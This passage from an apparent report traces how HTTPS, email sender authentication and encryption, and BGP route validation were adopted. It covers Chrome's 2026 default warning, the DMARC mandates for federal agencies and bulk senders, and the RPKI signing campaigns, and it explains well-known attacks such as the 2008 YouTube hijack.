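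Figures from Japan and South Korea narrow the explanation a little further. In 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded 36% of pages over HTTPS in Japan and 29% in South Korea. By the summer of 2026, more than 99% of the requests that Cloudflare received from people in either country used HTTPS. The two measures differ, but not by enough to account for such a large increase. An order to US agencies could hardly have caused the increase directly. Free certificates, browser changes and Google's search ranking reached both countries at overlapping times, so any of them could explain it.

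### What remains unencrypted

Chrome's HTTPS share reached 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off, according to Thompson and colleagues. An earlier Google statement, reported in 9to5Google's *Google says 5-10% of web traffic still HTTP*, suggests that the true figure was near the lower end of that range. Let's Encrypt, using data on Firefox users' connections, puts the encrypted share at about 80% worldwide, where it has stayed for years, and close to 95% in the United States. Part of the difference between the two browsers' figures may come from who reports data. In 2017 only 0.7% of Firefox users had opted in to reporting, whereas Chrome collected statistics unless users opted out.

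Much of the remaining HTTP traffic in Chrome goes to private sites, such as a company's internal pages or the settings page of a home router. Many routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. In October 2025, HTTPS accounted for 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows and 84% on Linux. Excluding private sites, the figures were 98% on Windows, nearly 97% on Linux, and over 99% on Android and Mac.

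HTTP pages on private sites are usually less dangerous because an attacker must be on the same local network to exploit them. On public sites, many HTTP connections redirect to HTTPS too quickly for the visitor to notice, but an attacker needs only one such connection to send the browser to a malicious page. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads and concluded that, for many of them, switching to HTTPS was not especially hard but had not received attention.

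Far fewer websites enforce encryption than offer it. HSTS, which enforces it, was active on 3% of Alexa's top million sites in early 2017 and on 36% of the mobile pages that HTTP Archive examined in 2025. In TechnologyChecker's scan, only about 4% of domains requested that browsers refuse plain HTTP from the first visit.

### Chrome changes its default

Google made "Always Use Secure Connections" Chrome's default in the autumn of 2026, as planned. With this setting, Chrome asks for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS. Google had offered the setting as an option since 2022. In October 2025 it announced that the setting would become the default a year later with Chrome 154, after becoming the default in April 2026 for the more than one billion users of Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing mode. Chrome 154 came out on 22 September 2026, according to Chrome for Developers' *Chrome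 154*, and on 21 October Google confirmed that the setting was on for everyone.

*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the "Not secure" label was too weak because people overlook it, it never appears during a brief redirect, and it otherwise appears only after the connection has exposed the visitor's data. The new warning appears before Chrome connects to the site.

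Google tried to keep the warnings rare. Chrome does not warn about private sites, and once a user has approved an HTTP site, it asks again only if the user stays away for at least two weeks. In a trial before the announcement, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in early data from the full rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Warnings are even rarer on phones.

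These figures measure inconvenience, but not how many attacks the change prevents. The change has also had no clear effect yet on the share of traffic that is encrypted. HTTPS's share of people's requests to Cloudflare passed 99% for the first time in September 2026, but Chrome 154 appeared only late that month, and Cloudflare had also changed how it tells people from bots. The warning is weaker than full enforcement because users can click through it or turn the setting off.

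Google says Chrome is the first browser to turn on a warning about sites without HTTPS for all users. Few public sites still lacked HTTPS, so Chrome could go first at little risk, despite Trammell's advice that competitors move together. In 2015, when more than half of page loads used HTTP, a similar warning would have interrupted people constantly.

The same position lets Google impose further changes at short notice. The cryptography in HTTPS needs replacing because future quantum computers may be able to break it. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Sites that depend on such a key have just over three months to get a new certificate before their visitors see a full-page warning. Website operators are well behind browser makers in the wider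 move to quantum-resistant cryptography. In mid-2026, about 70% of people's requests to Cloudflare came from software that supported quantum-resistant key agreement, compared with 9% of the servers behind the websites.

### Case record

- *Capability shipped*: 1991.
- *Protection specified*: the mid-1990s, as Netscape's SSL. The IETF published HTTPS in 2000.
- *Protection usable*: 2015, when Let's Encrypt began to issue free certificates automatically.
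- *Half adopted*: 2016, as a share of pages loaded in Chrome on desktop computers (switched on). Android followed in 2017.
- *Latest share*: 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows in October 2025, or 98% without private sites.
- *What moved it*: free automated certificates, especially for smaller sites, and pressure from browser makers, both with added urgency after the Snowden disclosures. The share that each contributed is unknown.

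## Sender authentication and encryption in email

Anyone can send an email that shows someone else's address as the sender. Since 2006 engineers have published three protections against forged senders, and mail servers can encrypt the connections between them. Nearly half of the million most popular domains now publish a policy on forged mail, but most of those policies specify no action for the receiving server to take.

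### Why anyone can write any sender address

Jonathan Postel wrote the specification for the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) in 1982. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* describes the Internet of that time as a small collection of military sites, universities and company laboratories whose members could all recognise one another. Connections were slow and unreliable, so SMTP's design emphasised reliable delivery.

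To deliver a message, the sending server connects to the recipient's server and gives a return address and the recipient's address, which together form the *envelope*. It then sends the message, which has its own "From" line. Mail programs display the "From" line, and most people never see the envelope. The sending server supplies both the return address and the "From" address, and SMTP neither checks them nor requires them to match.

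In *RFC 5321*, a revision of the SMTP standard, Klensin (2008) acknowledges that even "fairly casual users" can forge mail that fools a naive recipient. Klensin still calls attempts to restrict sender addresses "largely misguided", because people often have good reason to send mail on someone else's behalf or direct replies elsewhere. Klensin recommends digital signatures on the messages themselves.

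### One forged message, three checks

Suppose a criminal wants Ana to believe that an email came from her bank. The bank owns the domain bank.example and the criminal owns crook.example. The criminal's server sends Ana a message with billing@bank.example as the sender on both the envelope and the "From" line.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), first published as an RFC in 2006, lets a bank list in the domain name system the machines that may send its mail. If a criminal sends Ana an email from billing@bank.example and puts bank.example on the envelope too, her server looks up the bank's list and does not find the criminal's machine, so the check fails. But the criminal can put crook.example on the envelope instead and publish a list that includes this machine. SPF then passes, and Ana still sees billing@bank.example as the sender.

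DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which followed in 2007, adds a digital signature to each outgoing message. Ana's server can verify the signature with a public key that the signing domain publishes. The criminal does not have the bank's private key but can send the message unsigned or sign it as crook.example. A missing signature proves little, because the bank may not sign all its mail.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), published in 2015, starts from the address that Ana sees. Her server takes the domain on the "From" line, looks up the bank's DMARC record, and asks whether SPF or DKIM passed for that domain. In this case they passed only for crook.example, so the message fails. The bank's record also contains one of three policies for such messages:

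- *None* requests no action. Ana's server treats the message as it would have done without DMARC.
- *Quarantine* asks the server to put the message in the junk folder.
- *Reject* asks the server to refuse the message before delivery.

A bank that chooses "none" can still ask for reports. Participating mail providers then send it regular summaries of the mail that used its name, which reveal forgeries and its own misconfigured systems. If the bank publishes no record at all, Ana's server has no DMARC policy to apply. Chenard (2026) points out in *The State of DMARC 2026* that even "reject" does not stop a criminal who registers a similar-looking domain or breaks into a real account.

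### Legitimate mail that fails the checks

A strict policy can also block genuine mail. If Ana's university forwards her mail to another provider, the mail arrives from the university's server, which is not on the bank's SPF list. The bank's DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but it often breaks on a mailing list because many lists add a footer, which changes the signed text.

When a subscriber's provider rejects mail from a list, the list's software may also conclude that the subscriber's address no longer works and remove it. The IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026), which made DMARC a proposed standard that May, advises domains whose users post to mailing lists against a "reject" policy. It also says that receiving servers must not refuse a message solely because of that policy, and that if they have no other evidence, they should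 treat the policy as "quarantine".

The IETF concedes that few receivers take such precautions and doubts that its advice will change this. Mailing lists have adapted by replacing the writer's address on the "From" line with one of their own, an awkward fix that list operators now accept as unavoidable. People have worked on a better fix for ten years, but none is in wide use.

A large organisation's newsletters, invoices and surveys may come from dozens of outside companies, and mail from each must pass SPF or DKIM in the organisation's name before a strict policy is safe. Patrick Peterson, the founder of the email security company Agari, said in eWeek's *US Gov't Outpacing Enterprises in Adopting DMARC Email Security Policy* (2018) that an organisation could publish "none" in five minutes, but that moving to "reject" was the challenge. The IETF expects some domain owners to need many months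 of reports before they can be sure all their mail passes.

### Adoption before anyone required it

Hu and Wang (2018), in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, scanned Alexa's top million sites in January and October 2017. In October, 45.0% had a valid SPF record and 4.6% had a valid DMARC record, up from 40% and 1.1% in 2015. Only 0.6% had a DMARC policy of "reject".

Hu and Wang also sent forged messages to their own accounts at 35 popular email services. Under some conditions, the messages reached the inbox at 33 of them, including Gmail and Yahoo Mail. Only nine services ever warned users about an unverified sender. When a forgery used the address of one of the recipient's contacts or of another user of the same service, 25 services displayed the real person's photo, name card or past messages, which made the forgery more convincing.

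Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, contacted the mail administrators of 4,000 popular domains to find out why adoption was so low, and got answers from nine. One said they were motivated to check incoming mail but not to publish an SPF record, because publishing one mainly protects other providers' customers. Another thought too few others had adopted the protocols to make the work worthwhile, which is the threshold problem Ozment and Schechter described.

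Hu and colleagues could examine eight of the volunteer administrators' own mail systems. Seven checked incoming mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but only three published both an SPF and a DMARC record. Nine volunteers cannot represent all administrators, but this difference fits the incentives they described.

Administrators also feared that legitimate mail would fail authentication. One worried about forgetting a legitimate sender and having its mail rejected. Another said that departments at a large university buy marketing tools without telling the central computing staff, and that many administrators do not have time to find them all. Two pointed out that domains generally faced no penalty for publishing no authentication records.

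### The order to US federal agencies

The US Department of Homeland Security made SPF and DMARC compulsory for federal agencies on 16 October 2017. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, the text of the order, gave agencies 90 days to publish SPF and DMARC records, with a minimum DMARC policy of "none" and an address for reports. Within a year, they had to set the policy to "reject" on every domain they had registered directly and every host that sent mail. They also had to report their progress every 30 days, and the department checked it with its own scans.

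Agari found that fewer than 10% of federal domains had a DMARC policy of "reject" when DHS issued BOD 18-01. The share was 15% in January 2018 and 52% in July. It was 74% (851 of 1,144 domains) on the day before the deadline, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption*.

Other counts were lower. *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* (Davis, 2018) reports a figure of 67% from the non-profit Global Cyber Alliance. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* gives 60.5%, based on a government list of 1,311 domains and a test that included SPF. Agari's 851 domains would make up only 65% of Proofpoint's list, so the longer list could explain about two thirds of the difference between the two companies' figures. A third company, Valimail, also found many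 agencies late (SecurityWeek, 2018).

Most of the remaining agencies followed. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national email rules, puts DMARC adoption among the agencies at about 14% when the order appeared, over 91% within eighteen months and eventually over 99%. These percentages may include domains with policies weaker than "reject".

Large companies are a rough comparison group. In July 2018, Peterson said that about a third of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had a DMARC policy and 5% were at "reject". At that time, 81% of federal domains had a policy and 52% were at "reject". The order is the most plausible cause of the gap, although federal domains may have been easier to convert. Some only redirect visitors to another website, and a domain that sends no mail can adopt "reject" without losing any.

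### Rules for bulk senders

No government could require every domain owner to authenticate email, but a few companies run the mailboxes that most senders want to reach. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that anyone who sent either company's users 5,000 or more messages a day would have to use DMARC. *From Matrix to Metrics*, by Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, dates the start of the requirement to February 2024 for Yahoo and June 2024 for Google. Microsoft followed in May 2025. Bulk senders must now use SPF and DKIM and publish a valid DMARC record, or their mail may go to spam or bounce.

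Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept a DMARC policy of "none". Microsoft recommends "reject", while Google and Yahoo consider "none" sufficient to begin with. The companies don't require senders to collect reports. The federal order also began with "none" as the minimum, but its second deadline required agencies to adopt a stricter policy.

The rules appear to have substantially increased the publication of DMARC records. In EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report*, the share of the top 1.8 million domains with valid records rises from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin also finds a jump in adoption after the 2024 rules. Because the rules applied to bulk senders everywhere, neither series has an unaffected group for comparison.

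They did much less for enforcement. Berezin's scan of the top million domains on 18 July 2026 found 458,467 with a DMARC record, of which 46.9% enforced it by requesting "quarantine" or "reject" for all failing mail. The most common record, published by 58,064 domains, contained only the DMARC version and a policy of "none". Another 32,682 domains published the same text without the final semicolon, bringing the total to about a fifth of all domains with a record. The owners of these domains do not request the reports that would tell them whether a stricter policy was safe.

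Google and Yahoo probably accepted "none" deliberately. If they had demanded "reject" from the start, poorly prepared senders would have lost legitimate mail, including mail that Google's and Yahoo's users wanted. The weak rule kept wrongful rejections low and got many domain owners to publish a DMARC policy, but it gave them no reason to move to enforcement.

Few domain owners move from collecting reports to enforcing a policy on their own. Länge and colleagues scanned the top 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. Of the 19,625 domains that initially collected reports without enforcing, about 11% had moved to an enforcing policy by the end. Nearly 90% of all domains studied kept the same configuration throughout.

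The evidence fits a plateau in DMARC enforcement, the word Berezin uses in the title, better than a decline. Berezin found that the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before the July 2026 scan, but this is weak evidence that owners are relaxing their policies. Among the domains that adopted DMARC during the 2025 study, 63% started without enforcement, and newcomers like these lower the enforcing share even if no other domain changes its policy. In that study, the share of all domains with the strictest configuration rose from 13.1% to 14.8%.

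### Why the 2026 scans disagree

Other scans give quite different figures for the same year. Chenard examined the top 100,000 domains in August, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million domains scanned in February. The table also uses the totals that EasyDMARC (2026) gave in a press release.

| Scan | Domains | Publish a record | Publishers that enforce | All domains that enforce |
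|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | Top 100,000 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37% |
| Berezin | Top million | 46% | 46.9% | 22% |
| EasyDMARC | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 44% | 22.9% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in domain popularity. In Chenard's scan, among domains that published a DMARC policy, 83.4% of those in the top thousand enforced it, compared with 57.4% of those ranked between 90,000 and 100,000. Scans that reach further down the ranking include more owners with little time for email security. DMARCguard's *DMARC Enforcement Gap* cites a much broader count by the security company Red Sift, in which only 14.9% of 73.3 million domains had a DMARC record.

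EasyDMARC scanned a longer list than Berezin but found a higher publishing rate, a difference that list size cannot explain. The companies may have selected domains differently or applied different tests of a valid record. EasyDMARC and Chenard's company, Palisade, both work in email authentication and have a commercial interest in showing that many domains remain unprotected, but DMARC records are public, so anyone can repeat the scans. Länge and other university researchers cite a separate 2025 study in which about half of the top million domains had DMARC and fewer than 20% enforced it, which is close to Berezin's result.

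The enforcement rate also depends on how enforcement is defined. Länge and colleagues found that 47% of valid records in the top 100,000 enforced in April 2025, compared with Chenard's 64% sixteen months later. They counted a domain as unprotected if its policy for subdomains was "none", because a criminal could then write from an invented address such as billing@support.bank.example. They also excluded policies that applied "quarantine" to only some of the failing mail. Excluding all domains with a weaker subdomain policy or partial coverage from Chenard's count would lower the 64% to about 57%. The later date and a different selection of domains presumably account for the rest of the gap.

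Counting messages gives a more favourable picture than counting domains. According to Cloudflare figures cited by DMARCguard, 89% of the messages Cloudflare processed in early 2026 passed the DMARC check. The other 11% can include both forgeries and legitimate mail from badly configured systems, so the figure does not show how many attacks DMARC stopped.

SPF is nine years older than DMARC and more widely adopted. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 60.2% of the top million domains and on 56.5% of a list of 12 million. But half of the SPF records in Chenard's scan ended in a "soft fail", which means receivers should accept mail from unlisted machines and mark it as suspicious.

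### Encryption between mail servers

SMTP originally sent messages as readable text. With STARTTLS, the receiving server announces at the start of a connection that it can encrypt. The sending server accepts, and the two set up a TLS session, as a browser and a website do. If the sending server receives no announcement, it normally delivers the message unencrypted.

Because of this fallback, STARTTLS hinders someone who only listens to the traffic but not someone who can alter it. An attacker who controls a machine on the route can delete the announcement, and the sending server will then treat the receiving server as unable to encrypt. The message travels as readable text, and neither user gets a warning.

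MTA-STS (Mail Transfer Agent Strict Transport Security) closes this gap. The receiving domain publishes a policy over HTTPS stating that its mail servers support TLS and have valid certificates. Sending servers that support MTA-STS store the policy and refuse to deliver over a connection that doesn't meet it, but they have no such protection until they first obtain the policy. Portland State University's *Email Security* describes an alternative, DANE, which avoids this initial gap but requires the receiving domain to sign its DNS records. With either method, every mail server along the way can still read the message.

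STARTTLS became routine between large mail providers more easily than strict sender authentication did, partly because it almost never blocks legitimate mail. A provider can turn it on without knowing whether others have, since mail to servers without it still arrives. It also protects a connection as soon as the servers at both ends support it. Snowden's disclosure of mass interception gave providers a strong reason to want even this limited protection.

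Encryption also requires action from fewer people. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft received mail for 38.6% of the popular domains with mail servers in Berezin's data, and the share of domains that ran their own mail server had fallen from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%. A large provider can switch on encryption for all its customers at once, but it cannot safely choose a DMARC policy for them, because only a domain's owner can find out which outside companies send mail in its name. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* found that even among domains that used Microsoft 365 and had a DMARC record, about a third did not enforce it.

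Encryption's lead over sender authentication disappears when only enforced policies are counted. PowerDMARC (2026), another vendor, examined several hundred US domains and found that 49.0% used a DMARC policy of "reject" to ask receivers to refuse forged mail, but only 1.7% used MTA-STS to make senders refuse unencrypted delivery. Nearly 96% of these domains had a DMARC record, far more than in the broad scans, so the sample probably overstates adoption elsewhere.

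### Case record

These entries describe sender authentication.

- *Capability shipped*: 1982.
- *Protection specified*: 2006 for SPF, 2007 for DKIM and 2015 for DMARC.
- *Protection usable*: 2015 for a domain with few senders. Large organisations may still need many months to reach "reject" safely.
- *Half adopted*: by April 2025, as the share of the top 100,000 domains with a DMARC record (switched on). Enforcement has not reached half of the domains in any of the broad scans.
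- *Latest share*: 46% of the top million domains had a DMARC record in July 2026, and 22% enforced it.
- *What moved it*: the bulk-sender rules of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft for publishing a record, and the 2017 order for enforcement on US federal domains.

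## Route checking in Internet routing

Encrypted web pages and authenticated email still depend on data reaching the right network. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another where to send data. BGP originally had no way to check whether these directions were true. By September 2026, 70% of the Internet's routes matched a signed record of which network may announce them, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). A much smaller share of networks rejects routes that contradict their records, and hardly any networks can check the rest of a route's path.

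### How Pakistan Telecom captured YouTube

The Internet joins almost 88,000 separately run networks, such as Internet providers, universities and large companies, each with its own number. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number and passes it on, so distant networks receive a path, a list of the networks that data must cross. If a network receives two routes to the same block, it often uses the one with the shorter path. If one block lies inside another, it uses the route to the smaller block, however long the path.

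Engineers designed BGP in the late 1980s and first deployed it when the Internet had fewer than 500 networks (Huston, 2019, *Network Protocols and Their Use*). A BGP announcement contains no proof that the network at the end of the path holds the announced addresses.

On 24 February 2008 Pakistan's government wanted to block YouTube. The website used three addresses, all within a range of 1,024 that YouTube announced. At 18:47 UTC the country's main carrier, Pakistan Telecom, announced a range of 256 that contained all three. Its provider, PCCW Global, did not check the announcement, according to an account on CircleID, and passed it on. *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by RIPE NCC, which allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East, shows that the false route reached its full spread within two minutes. Because Pakistan Telecom's range was smaller than YouTube's, networks around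 the world sent requests for YouTube to Pakistan, where they went unanswered.

After 80 minutes, YouTube responded by announcing the same block of 256 addresses, so its route competed with the false one. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, noted that YouTube's own providers appeared not to accept the new announcement, and warned that strict filters on customers can backfire. At 20:18 YouTube announced the two halves of the block separately. These should have overridden the false route everywhere, but many networks ignore blocks as small as 128 addresses. The capture ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes.

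### Three protections and what each would have done

*Origin records* are part of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a certificate system run by the five regional registries that allocate Internet addresses. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record stating which network may announce the block and how small the announced pieces may be. Other networks download these records and check each announcement against them. An announcement is *valid* if it matches a record, *invalid* if it contradicts one, and *not found* if no record covers the block.

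If a record had existed for YouTube's addresses, Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have been invalid, and PCCW could have rejected it instead of passing it on. If PCCW had not checked, other networks could still have rejected the false route and kept the real one. However, their data could still have reached Pakistan through a network that had accepted the false route.

BGPsec covers the whole path. Each network signs the route before passing it to the next, so nobody can invent or remove a step unnoticed. BGPsec alone would not have stopped Pakistan Telecom, which truthfully listed itself as the end of the path. It would stop a subtler attack, in which an attacker puts YouTube's network number at the end of the path and its own number in front. Such a route can look valid to a network that checks only the origin.

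Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) describes a criminal use of this trick. In August 2022, an attacker announced a block of 256 Amazon addresses with an Amazon network number at the end of the path. Amazon's record permitted blocks that small, so the announcement counted as valid. For about two and a half hours, the attacker could send users of a cryptocurrency service to a fake site, and stole roughly $235,000.

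With *ASPA* (Autonomous System Provider Authorization), a network publishes a signed list of its providers, the networks it pays to carry its traffic to the rest of the Internet. If a path shows YouTube passing a route up to Pakistan Telecom, and Pakistan Telecom is not on YouTube's list, PCCW can reject the path. ASPA can also detect *route leaks*, which origin checks miss because the origin is correct. In a leak, a customer passes one provider's routes to another and ends up carrying traffic between them.

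| Protection | What happened: Pakistan Telecom announces the block as its own | The subtler attack: it adds YouTube's number to the end of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Origin record, with rejection | Stops it | Stops it only if the record forbids blocks that small |
| BGPsec | Does not stop it alone | Stops it if networks refuse unsigned routes |
| ASPA, with rejection | Does not stop it | PCCW can stop it if YouTube has listed its providers |

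A record that forbids small blocks has a cost too. It would have made YouTube's own emergency announcements invalid until YouTube changed the record.

### What each protection needs from others

Origin checking is useful even when only some networks adopt it. A network that rejects invalid routes still accepts routes that have no signed record, so it can still reach networks that have not signed. An address holder who signs gains protection as soon as a few large carriers reject invalid routes. Origin checking therefore mostly avoids the problem that held back signed email, which needed many users before it was useful.

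Origin checking depends on the servers that distribute the records. Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues (2025), in *A first look at common RPKI publication practices*, could not fetch data from 10 of the 100 distribution points they found, although the five registries' own servers supplied 91% of the authorisations. If a server stays down until its records expire, the routes usually become "not found". Networks accept such routes, so the connection normally keeps working without the protection.

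BGPsec needs much wider participation because the chain of signatures breaks at the first network that does not take part. As long as networks accept unsigned routes, an attacker can leave the signatures out, as a forger can with email. Routers must also do cryptographic work on the announcements themselves. Huston argues that operators would not bear the cost of such schemes.

ASPA avoids both problems. A separate computer verifies the signatures and sends the router a plain list, so the router does no cryptography (Bruijnzeels, 2026, *ASPA*). If nobody has published a list for a step in the path, that step counts as unknown and is no reason to reject the route. Protection therefore increases with each published list, although a path with many unknown steps gets little of it.

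### Two decades of signing

In about 2000, researchers proposed S-BGP, the signed-path scheme whose adoption Chan and colleagues later simulated. The IETF began work on RPKI in 2006, two years before the YouTube incident. The registries issued their first certificates in 2011, and the IETF published the standards in 2012.

For years few holders signed records, and in early 2022 about a third of routes had one. On 1 May 2024 the share passed 50% for IPv4 routes, which use the Internet's older and still dominant addresses. Madory and Snijders had predicted the month a year earlier (*RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). The share then grew modestly until it jumped in 2026.

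| Date | Share with a valid record | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About a third | Routes |
| 1 May 2024 | Just over 50% | IPv4 routes |
| February 2026 | 60.3% | IPv4 routes |
| 1 April 2026 | 61.7% | IPv4 routes |
| 28 September 2026 | 70.3% | All routes |

The February figure comes from *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific. The April figure comes from Gorman's *Routing Security Update* (2026). The last row, from IPinfo, also includes routes that use the newer IPv6 addresses, which may partly explain why its figure is higher than April's.

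Counting addresses or traffic changes the result again. In September 2026, valid routes covered 65.0% of announced IPv4 addresses. In May 2024, half of the routes were valid, but Madory and Snijders found that 70.3% of the traffic in their sample went to valid routes, because large content companies and consumer Internet providers had already signed theirs.

### Signing without rejecting

A signed record helps block a route announcement that contradicts it only if a network rejects that announcement. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, and APNIC found support for rejecting invalid routes at 26.6% of the points it measured.

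Regions that lead in signing can lag in rejection. In a 2025 study of why holders do not sign, Gouda, Fontugne and Testart found records for almost 80% of the IPv4 address space in RIPE NCC's region but only about 40% in the region of ARIN, the North American registry. APNIC puts rejection at 61.3% in ARIN's region, 35.3% in RIPE NCC's and 13.2% in its own.

Operators sign first because the risk is low, and delay rejecting invalid routes because they fear losing legitimate traffic. The fear is reasonable, since the Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* attributes more than 96% of invalid IPv4 routes to misconfiguration. In Trammell's terms, spurious failures far outnumber attacks. Even RIPE NCC, which runs part of the certificate system, long avoided rejecting invalid routes on its own network because, as Trenaman explains, people considered it harmful to drop a member's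 routes over an incorrect record.

Many of these errors would do no damage, however. Kloots found many address blocks from the French research network Renater among the invalid routes at the Dutch research network SURFnet. The blocks were smaller than Renater's own record allowed. In the example Kloots checked, a larger, valid block covered the same addresses along the same path, so SURFnet could drop the invalid route and the data would still arrive.

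Other errors do cut people off. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* recounts how a misconfigured record took North Korea's small Internet offline. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange España's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and changed the Spanish carrier's records, which made many of its routes invalid. At the low point for one route that Madory and Snijders tracked, fewer than 20% of the monitored networks still had it. The attack worked only because so many networks enforced the records.

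### Why a minority of networks protects many others

Only 12.3% of networks are fully protected from invalid routes and 36.2% do no checking, according to measurements that Ipregistry cites. Yet IPinfo found that a typical valid route reached 596 of the routers that feed public routing archives, while a typical invalid one reached two.

That contrast overstates the effect of rejection. Some invalid routes are internal ones that their owners never meant to spread, and these would reach few routers anyway, so Madory and Snijders excluded routes seen by fewer than ten routers. The remaining invalid routes reached 62.5 routers on average in April 2024, a quarter fewer than in early 2022. Madory and Snijders also tracked routes that engineers make invalid on purpose for testing, and these spread much less than valid test routes from the same sources. Kentik more cautiously estimates that invalid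 routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet.

A small number of carriers produce most of this effect. When a carrier at the centre of the network drops a route, the networks that depend on it never receive that route, even if they don't check routes themselves. The simulation by Chan and colleagues had suggested that the best-connected networks matter most, although it modelled a different protocol.

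### How rejection began

Small networks tried rejecting invalid routes before the large carriers did. In *deploying RPKI based Origin Validation*, Lucente (2018) quotes a July 2018 message from the engineer Job Snijders, who reported that the Dutch company Amsio had started rejecting invalid routes six months earlier and that another, Fusix, had just joined it. Snijders called them the first commercial Internet providers to do so. Until then, checking had seemed limited to universities and "toy networks". Two large exchange points, where many networks connect, were already checking routes.

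In the same discussion, Vijsma (2018) described a fault that a hosting company had fixed within a day, and recommended rejecting invalid routes. A few such reports gave larger operators some evidence that customers would tolerate rejection, though they could not prove that it was safe for a global carrier.

AT&T began dropping invalid routes soon afterwards (Tinka and Maddison, *RPKI Route Origin Validation*). In April 2019 two African carriers, SEACOM and Workonline, announced that they had begun doing the same. The blogger benjojo counted 616 networks that filtered routes, up from 50 a year earlier, and attributed the growth to large carriers. By 2022 all but two of the carriers that don't buy connectivity from anyone else were rejecting invalid routes. Zayo, one of the two, began rejecting them from its customers in April 2024.

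When large carriers began rejecting routes that conflicted with signed records, signing became more useful because it limited how far a hijacker's route could spread. The rejections also pushed owners to fix faulty records, since customers could no longer blame a lost route on one strict provider.

### Obstacles to signing

*ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) examined the routes that still had no record in April 2025, using routing data, registry records and consultations with network operators. The results suggest that the obstacles are more organisational than technical.

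Some holders probably do not know about the system or see little reason to use it. Internet providers had records for 79% of their IPv4 routes, compared with 27% for academic networks and 21% for government networks. Gouda and colleagues infer a lack of awareness from such gaps, but they did not measure awareness directly, and weaker incentives or fewer staff could also explain the gaps.

Planning the records is harder than publishing them, because a record for a large block of addresses can make existing announcements of smaller blocks inside it invalid. The holder has to find all of these announcements and sign records for the smallest blocks first. Gouda and colleagues found no standard procedure for this, so they wrote one, along with a tool that suggests which records to create and in what order.

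Large carriers often lend parts of their address space to customers who announce these parts themselves, and a careless record could disconnect those customers. Some contracts also require the customer to request a record before the carrier may issue it. Operators of several of the largest carriers confirmed that coordinating with customers had slowed them down.

Legal agreements are another obstacle. Organisations that received North American addresses before ARIN existed must sign a contract with ARIN before they can publish records there, and large US federal holders, including the Defense Department, had not done so. ARIN also requires an agreement from anyone who uses its records, including networks that use them to reject invalid routes. Slightly more networks accept an invalid test route when the contradicting record is ARIN's, and Madory and Snijders suspect this is because some providers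 refuse the agreement.

Adoption can also reverse. Gouda and colleagues show five networks that had signed much or all of their address space, some for years, and later had almost none of it signed. The researchers could not determine why, but the certificates may have expired without anyone renewing them.

Of the IPv4 routes without a record, 47% needed little technical effort to get one, because the holder had already activated the system, the route contained no smaller announced blocks, and no customer was using the addresses. Ten organisations held about a fifth of these routes, and China Mobile held the most.

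RIPE NCC and its Latin American counterpart, whose regions had the highest adoption, offered training and improved their websites for issuing records. Gouda and colleagues hypothesize that this may have helped. Some cloud companies also require a record from customers who bring their own addresses. A US mandate cannot explain the early growth, because the Federal Communications Commission only published its proposal on the subject in 2024, when about half of all routes already had records.

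### China signs its routes

Valid routes covered 3.7% of China's IPv4 addresses in September 2025 and 83.0% a year later. China's national registry, CNNIC, published most of the new records between April and July 2026 on behalf of the country's large carriers. Kentik counted 2,336 separate authorisations from CNNIC on 1 April and 95,535 on 20 July. A single record for China Mobile's main network grew from 69 authorisations to almost 20,000.

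This campaign accounted for nearly 60% of the worldwide increase in protected IPv4 addresses that year. Outside China, the protected share rose from 58.0% to 63.2%, a slightly smaller rise than the year before. The jump in the global figure therefore does not mean that address holders everywhere are signing faster.

A registry changed China's position in under four months, which suggests that technical difficulty had little to do with the earlier situation. Gouda and colleagues had blamed a lack of incentives from the government and the market. APNIC reported in March 2026 that CNNIC had committed to improving routing security, but neither source explains what prompted the decision. The campaign covered only signing, so it does not show that Chinese carriers have begun to reject invalid routes.

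### Forged paths

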